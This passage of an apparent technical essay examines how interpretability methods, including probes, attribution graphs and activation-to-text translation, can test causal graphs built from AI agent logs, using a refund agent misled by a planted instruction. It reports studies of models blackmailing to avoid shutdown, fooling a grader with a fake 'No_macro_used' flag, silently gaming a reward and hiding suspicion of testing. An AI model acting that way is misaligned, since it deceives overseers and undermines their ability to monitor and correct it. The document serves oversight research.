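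An artificial edit can also overstate the role of reasoning if it introduces text the model would almost never write. The thought about hating humans had a large effect, but it doesn't explain the lists of scientists the model ordinarily writes. In the refund run, adding "but I can't confirm it" to the sentence about the manager lowered the refund rate to 0.15. If the agent writes such a doubt in only one run in a thousand, the edit shows a useful place to intervene but does little to explain why refunds vary from run to run. Resampling shows how often the doubt appears without editing, though it can't test a sentence that never appears in the samples.

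### When the outcome is an action

*Project Ariadne* tests what it calls an agent, but it measures written answers rather than actions. Its author reversed the first reasoning step of an agent based on GPT-4o, let it continue from there, and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet compare the new answer with the original. The answer stayed nearly the same in 92% of cases on general knowledge, 96% on science and 20% on math and logic. In one case, the altered step denied that humans cause global warming, but the agent gave almost the same answer as before.

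These figures are uncertain. The paper describes a set of 500 questions, but its discussion refers to 30 audited responses. The rates for the three subjects can't all come from those 30, because 92% and 96% alone would require at least 35 responses. The paper also counts an unchanged answer as a violation even if the agent noticed the contradiction and corrected it in writing.

*Breaking the Chain* includes a test in which the model must make a tool call, passing the rubric marks to a tool that calculates the score instead of adding them up itself. Models followed edited marks almost as reliably as their own, with a gap below 3 percentage points in most cases, so much of the earlier inconsistency on grading had come from the calculation. On the programming task, having to pass the record to a tool stopped the stronger models from working out the answer directly from the code.

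In this test, though, the model mainly had to copy an intermediate result into a tool call. The equivalent for the shop would be an agent that has written "manager approved: yes" and then passes that value to the refund tool. Changing the value to "no" would probably change the call, but that wouldn't show whether the agent chose the refund tool because it believed the manager had approved.

The blackmail experiment is closer to the refund case because the assistant can choose among several actions, including accepting the shutdown and appealing to colleagues. The harmful action is an email, which the assistant can send in the simulation by writing a tool request. But the researchers studied a single dramatic scenario and started only with responses that ended in blackmail. Their results show which sentences sustained that outcome, but not how often written reasoning drives an agent's ordinary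 tool calls.

### Small models and frontier models

Most of the detailed evidence comes from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, though a few experiments used much larger open models, such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B. GPT-4o, released in 2024, is the only closed model whose reasoning the researchers edited. Hao and colleagues excluded closed reasoning models because their thinking isn't public. Outside researchers therefore can't run the same tests on the leading commercial models, although the companies that run them could.

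The results for smaller models don't form a simple trend to extrapolate from. In *Breaking the Chain*, larger models followed edited rubrics more reliably but relied less on edited program records. If the pattern in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* continues, the effect of editing a model's reasoning will depend on how hard the task is for that model. An 8-billion-parameter model might need to work through a refund policy with several exceptions in writing. A frontier model might apply the same policy without written steps, so editing its reasoning would have less effect on the refund.

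## Comparing the reconstructed graph with the model's internal computation

If a frontier model can apply the refund policy without written steps, editing its written reasoning won't explain the refund, because the model computed the decision in its activations between reading the context and making the call. Researchers who have a model's weights can measure and change those activations, so they can check some of the claims in a log-derived graph against the network.

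### What agreement would mean

The nodes in a log-derived graph are pieces of text, such as a message or a tool call. A network has thousands of activations at every layer and token position, and they aren't labeled to show which of them, if any, correspond to a given node. Comparing the graph with the network requires a rule for when a coarse causal model correctly describes a detailed one.

The theory of causal abstraction supplies such a rule. Beckers and Halpern gave a general definition in *Abstracting Causal Models* (2019). It starts with a translation, τ, from each state of the detailed model to a state of the coarse one. The coarse model is correct if the following holds for every intervention i in a chosen set:

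τ(detailed outcome under i) = coarse outcome under the translation of i

In other words, intervening on the network and then translating the result gives the same answer as translating the intervention and then running the coarse model.

Geiger and colleagues developed the theory for neural networks in *Causal Abstraction* (2023). They show that the main kind of abstraction combines dropping variables, merging variables and merging values. A graph built from logs does all three, since it leaves out the activations, treats the many tokens of a policy page as one variable, and treats every wording of a refund request as the same value.

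An investigator can test an arrow between two events without examining the network's internals. For example, a replay with a different policy page tests the arrow from the page to the refund. Internal evidence is for claims about what happened within a model call, such as the claim that the network represented the message as a manager's approval and issued the refund for that reason.

### An interchange intervention on two toy networks

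The standard test is an interchange intervention. The experimenter runs the network on one input (the source), saves some of its activations, and inserts them at the same place while the network processes another input (the base). If those activations represent a variable in the coarse model, the output should change as though that variable had the value it takes on the source input.

Suppose the coarse model of the refund decision has two inputs. M is 1 if the message claims that a manager approved the refund, and D is 1 if the order is within the 30-day limit. An intermediate variable E, for "exception granted", equals M. The agent issues a refund if E or D is 1. Here are two tiny networks with two internal values each:

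| | h₁ | h₂ | Refund if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | M | D | h₁ or h₂ is 1 |
| Network B | M | 1 if M or D is 1 | h₂ is 1 |

Both networks issue refunds in exactly the same cases. They would produce identical logs, and replays with edited messages couldn't tell them apart.

The investigator suspects that h₁ carries E. The base run is a late order with no claim of approval (M = 0, D = 0), and both networks refuse the refund. The source run is a late order with the claim (M = 1, D = 0), so its h₁ is 1. When the investigator inserts that value into the base run, the coarse model predicts a refund. Network A issues one because h₁ is now 1. Network B still refuses because its decision depends only on h₂, which is 0. The coarse model therefore describes A correctly and B incorrectly, even though h₁ holds the right information in both.

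Researchers summarize many such swaps by the share in which the network and the coarse model agree, which *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) presents as the degree of abstraction. The four possible inputs give 16 pairs of base and source. Network A agrees with the coarse model on all 16. Network B agrees on 12, or 75%, although its h₁ has no effect. The coarse model predicts a changed outcome in only four pairs, and B gets all four wrong. A high score therefore means little without a separate score for the swaps that should change the outcome.

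The two mechanisms also need different safeguards. Suppressing h₁ would stop A from issuing refunds on late orders but would not affect B.

Real networks usually spread a variable across many activations. Geiger and colleagues also define distributed interchange interventions, which first transform a set of activations so that such a variable can be swapped as a unit. With large language models, researchers generally accept approximate agreement between the graph and the model's computation.

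### Decoding tool-call dependencies from activations

Sun and Kazakov searched an agent's activations for the dependency graph they had built by matching text. They ran Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, on 120 retail customer-service tasks from tau-bench and kept the 105 runs with at least two tool calls. These runs contain 1,129 pairs of an earlier and a later call.

For each pair of calls, they recorded the residual stream (the vector that each layer reads and adds to) just after each call ended, and averaged it over seven layers. They trained a linear probe, a classifier that can only compute a weighted sum of these numbers, to predict whether the matching rule had produced an edge between the two calls. They tested the probe on each run after training it on the others. The scores below are AUROC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random linked pair above a random unlinked one.

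| What the classifier could use | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Activations, trained on shuffled labels | 0.491 |
| Position, plus activations from a network with random weights | 0.738 |
| Position in the run | 0.792 |
| Position and tool names | 0.823 |
| Position, tool names and overlapping text | 0.830 |
| Activations of Qwen3-32B | 0.869 |

The probe beat position alone by 0.0775 (95% confidence interval 0.032 to 0.127), so the activations contain information about the edges that call order does not. Still, position alone achieved about four fifths of the probe's improvement over guessing.

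The comparison with overlapping text is weaker than it looks, because the labels come from a rule about that overlap and a program that applied the rule would score 1.0. The 0.830 reflects the 36 summary features that the researchers chose. The probe also reads the network after the network has written the later call, when the copied value is already in the text, so its success doesn't show that the network represented the dependency before choosing the call.

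Sun and Kazakov count 286 of the 1,129 pairs as linked in the main text of their paper but 414 in an appendix, and they don't explain the difference. The result still held under the stricter labeling rule, which accepts only complete identifiers. The activations scored 0.947, while the score for position fell to 0.658.

Indirect links were easier to decode. When one call fed another only through calls in between, the probe scored 0.986, compared with 0.823 for position. Sun and Kazakov caution that the unlinked pairs in this test may have been easier to recognize. They also found gains over position on two other benchmarks, ToolHop (0.161) and ComplexFuncBench (0.060). On TaskBench, where the model plans every call at once, the probe scored 0.888 on indirect links and position scored 0.891. They had predicted this because call order reveals most of the plan in that setting. But TaskBench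 came with its own dependency graphs, so the clearest check against labels that the matching rule didn't produce showed no gain on indirect links.

Sun and Kazakov also argue that the probe follows the structure of the dependencies rather than the particular identifiers that pass between calls. In the retail runs, changing an identifier in a tool's result had a negligible effect on the decoded graph's errors (an effect size of 0.06), but so did emptying the result (0.00). The large effect reported for emptying the result (0.87) can't be compared with the 0.06, because it measures how far the decoded graph itself moved, not how much its errors changed. A second test on ComplexFuncBench, with the agent's later calls held fixed, supports the claim better. In that test, changing an identifier barely affected the decoded graph (0.02), while emptying the result affected it strongly (0.70).

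### Patching that moved the probe and left the tool call alone

A probe can decode h₁ perfectly from both toy networks, even though one of them does not use h₁. To test whether the agent's network used the information, Sun and Kazakov collected 80 pairs of runs that had called the same tools up to some point but differed in one dependency edge. They replaced the activations at the earlier call in one run with those from the other (activation patching).

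Patching activations that the probe reads directly is almost guaranteed to change its output. The researchers therefore also let the change spread through the network and read the probe at a later call that they had not patched. After a patch at layer 57 of 64, the later reading moved toward the other run in 87.5% of the pairs, by an average of 0.0082. A patch at layer 14 had no clear effect, and one at layer 41 moved the reading away from the other run.

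The agent's next tool call never changed. The same was true of Llama 3.3 70B.

Network B would behave this way, but that doesn't prove that the agent's network resembles B. The patch altered only one layer at one position, and the original tool results were still in the context, so the network could read the same information from other positions. Sun and Kazakov therefore limit their claim to what the network represents.

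Even a perfect probe could not have shown that the log-derived graph was complete, because both of the paper's rules add an edge only when a value from one call reappears in the arguments of another. The paper acknowledges that this excludes dependencies through a transformed value, such as a count. The rules also miss the dependency when the agent makes a call because an earlier one returned but reuses nothing from it. The reference graph would also have no edge for a hidden instruction that left no text in the refund call, so a probe that detected the instruction's influence would be penalized for a false positive.

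### Attribution graphs

Probes test for a relationship that the researcher has already defined. Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced a method that instead traces which internal features contributed to a particular token. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) used this method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku.

The method begins by training a replacement for the parts of the network that process each token position separately. The replacement computes with features, which are patterns of activation that occur rarely and often correspond to something recognizable, such as "a number ending in 5". For a given prompt, the researchers hold attention fixed at its original values and add error terms that make up any difference between the replacement and the real network. The input to each feature t is then a sum:

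inputₜ = Σₛ aₛwₛₜ + error terms + constant

Here aₛ is the activity of an earlier feature s, and wₛₜ is the strength of its connection to t on this prompt. The arrow from s to t has weight aₛwₛₜ. The researchers remove the weakest arrows, group similar features by hand, and test the main groups by suppressing or boosting them in the original model.

A model's account of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used two paths in parallel. One estimated the sum, and the other used the final digits, 6 and 9, to work out that the answer ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

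The reasoning a model writes before its answer can match its internal computation, but it doesn't always. Researchers asked a model for 5 times the square root of 0.64, rounded down. The model wrote that the root is 0.8 and multiplied it by 5, and the attribution graph showed it computing the root and then using it. When they replaced the root with the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't compute internally, it still wrote down a value, but the graph showed no sign that it had calculated one.

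In a third version, the user mentioned getting 4 by hand. The model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. According to the attribution graph, it had arrived at 0.8 by working backward from the user's 4 and the upcoming multiplication by 5. An investigator with only the transcript would probably draw arrows from the cosine problem to 0.8 and from 0.8 to the answer, but miss the arrow from the user's 4 to 0.8. A replay without the user's remark could also have revealed that influence, but the investigator would have had to think of trying it.

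### What attribution graphs leave out

Without the error terms, the replacement model predicted the same next token as the original model only about half the time in Anthropic's tests. The error terms correct the output without explaining it, and they can hide an important cause.

Holding attention fixed leaves another gap. Attention determines which earlier positions the network draws on, so an attribution graph can show that information came from the planted instruction without showing why the network attended there and not to the refund policy. Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, describe a case where a change in attention explained the model's errors. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 of their two-option questions correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would do harm with the answer, accuracy fell to 48.1%. Features that detect harm had combined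 with a refusal feature to reduce attention to the correct option, and suppressing that single refusal feature raised accuracy to 93%. The intervention is good evidence for the mechanism, although Goel and colleagues present the work as preliminary.

The published graphs also come from cases where the method worked. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues reported that it gave them a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They found long prompts especially difficult, which is a serious limitation for studying agents, because an agent's context grows with every tool call.

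### Translating activations into text

A newer group of methods turns activations into words. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of a model together. One receives an activation vector h from a middle-to-late layer and writes a short description of it. The other reads only the description and tries to rebuild the vector, producing ĥ. Training rewards the pair for making ĥ close to h. The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

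FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the average vector and E is an average over many activations. Always guessing h̄ scores 0, and a perfect reconstruction scores 1. The trained pairs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This objective doesn't require the descriptions to be true, or even readable. The researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude, which kept the descriptions in ordinary English. They also checked whether the descriptions carried information in a private code by paraphrasing them, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. These changes lowered the reconstruction score only slightly, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the words.

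One of their cases is directly relevant to log-derived graphs. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, a user asked an arithmetic question whose answer is 491 and told the model to use a tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The translated activations suggested that it had calculated 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this account. Both numbers contributed to the final answer, but the one the model had computed while reading the question contributed more.

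If the tool had worked, the log would have shown a result of 491 followed by an answer of 491. A matching rule would have drawn an edge from the tool to the answer and graded it as observed. But the model might have answered 491 whatever the tool returned. The rigged tool revealed this because its result differed from the one the model computed itself, and a replay with an altered tool result would do the same.

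In other cases, the model never wrote about what influenced it. A version of Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros, but it used one and added a variable named "No_macro_used" with the value True. According to the translations, the model was reasoning about a grader and treating the variable as a way to mislead it. In a simpler experiment, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

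To test this last interpretation, the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the translations. They rebuilt one vector from the original translations and one from the edited ones, then added the difference to the model's activations at a single token of the system prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than it did after a random change. Since the edit included neither a particular number nor the word "odd", it probably altered how the model represented the reward. The behavior itself depended on the size of the reward and on sampling details, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

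### How far to trust the translations

The translations often contain false details. For a passage about Korean history, one translation named a historical source that the passage didn't mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighboring tokens were more reliable. The researchers could check claims about the text the model had read, but not claims about what the model was thinking.

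The researchers used indirect evidence for one kind of hidden thought, the suspicion of being tested. They made test prompts more realistic, pushed the model's activations toward or away from the idea of a test, and compared tests with ordinary use. The translations generally mentioned testing more often or less often, as expected, including in transcripts where the model wrote nothing about it. The rate exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on 7 of those 10 the model's output never mentioned a suspicion. In ordinary coding sessions, the method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations.

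These figures are useful for comparing conditions, but not as probabilities of what the model believed. A transcript counted as positive if any of its 50 sampled tokens did. On a blackmail test, the translations mentioned testing less often than the model's own writing, partly because the random sample could easily miss the relevant passage.

The translator can also add content that isn't in the vector. It is a full language model, so it might produce a plausible thought from a vector that contains only the topic. In the refund run, a translation reading "following the manager's approval" might reflect the state that led to the decision, or only that the message mentions a manager. An intervention could distinguish these explanations, but repetition across tokens wouldn't, since the message remains in the context throughout.

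Describing each activation takes about 500 tokens, so the researchers consider it impractical to translate every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. For longer transcripts, an investigator has to choose which tokens to translate, and will probably use the log to choose them.

Simpler tools give less detail but are also less able to produce false detail. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers also introduced in 2026, uses one linear map per layer to list concepts that a model represents partway through its computation. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version that more reliably recovers intermediate results the model used in its reasoning. Anthropic describes related work on an internal "workspace" in Claude that holds thoughts that don't appear in its output.

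### Anthropic's change of priorities

The interpretability teams at Anthropic and Google DeepMind no longer make a complete account of a network's mechanisms their main goal. Anthropic's team historically pursued such an account by breaking the network into interpretable parts, but it now concentrates on work that can help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, December 3, 2026). Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, as Smith and seven colleagues explained in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

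One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning may become less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Lindsey also points to a growing need to investigate incidents, which often depends on finding out what the model was "thinking" when it acted and which parts of its context drove the decision. A log-derived graph is supposed to show which parts of the context drove the decision.

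According to Lindsey, the concern about unwritten reasoning makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects a model's activations directly. One such method translates activations into text, but the translations contain false details, so they are better for suggesting a cause than for establishing one.

### Which claims about the refund the internals could settle

An investigator who has the weights and the full context can recompute the activations, apart from small rounding differences, so nobody needs to have saved them during the run. But the refund log lacks the agent's reasoning. Activations recomputed without that reasoning would be those of an agent that never wrote it, so internal methods can't make up for missing text.

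Suppose the shop runs an open-weight model and did keep the full context. These are some claims it could then examine:

| Claim from the log | Internal test | What the test could establish |
|---|---|---|
| The 80 in the refund came from the order lookup | Insert activations for a price of 90 at that position | Confirmed if the refund becomes 90 |
| The refund used the order number in the message, not the copy in the order record | Change the activations at one copy at a time | Confirmed or corrected if one copy controls the call |
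| The policy page had no influence, since the call copied nothing from it | Trace or patch its contribution to the choice of tool | Corrected if changing that contribution changes the choice |
| The agent issued the refund because it accepted the claim of approval | Swap the suspected representation between messages with and without the claim | Supported if refunds change as predicted |
| This customer would have received a refund without the hidden instruction | None | Undecided without the sampler's method and random draws |

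In the first four rows, a positive result is more informative than a negative one. If inserting 90 changes the refund, the activations at that position affected the amount. If the refund stays at 80, the network may have copied the price to later positions before the investigator intervened, which could also explain Sun and Kazakov's unchanged tool calls. The investigator can widen the patch to cover those positions, but patching most of the context is little different from replaying the run with another order record.

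Replay is the easier test for the first three claims, and it measures the effect on the agent's real behavior. It can't settle the fourth claim, because when a message contains both a false approval and a planted command, accepting the approval and obeying the command can lead to the same refund. Testing one message that only claims approval and another that only gives the command would show what each can do alone, but not which one the network relied on when they appeared together. To find that out, the investigator must intervene on the network, and if the shop's agent runs on a closed model, only the provider can do that.
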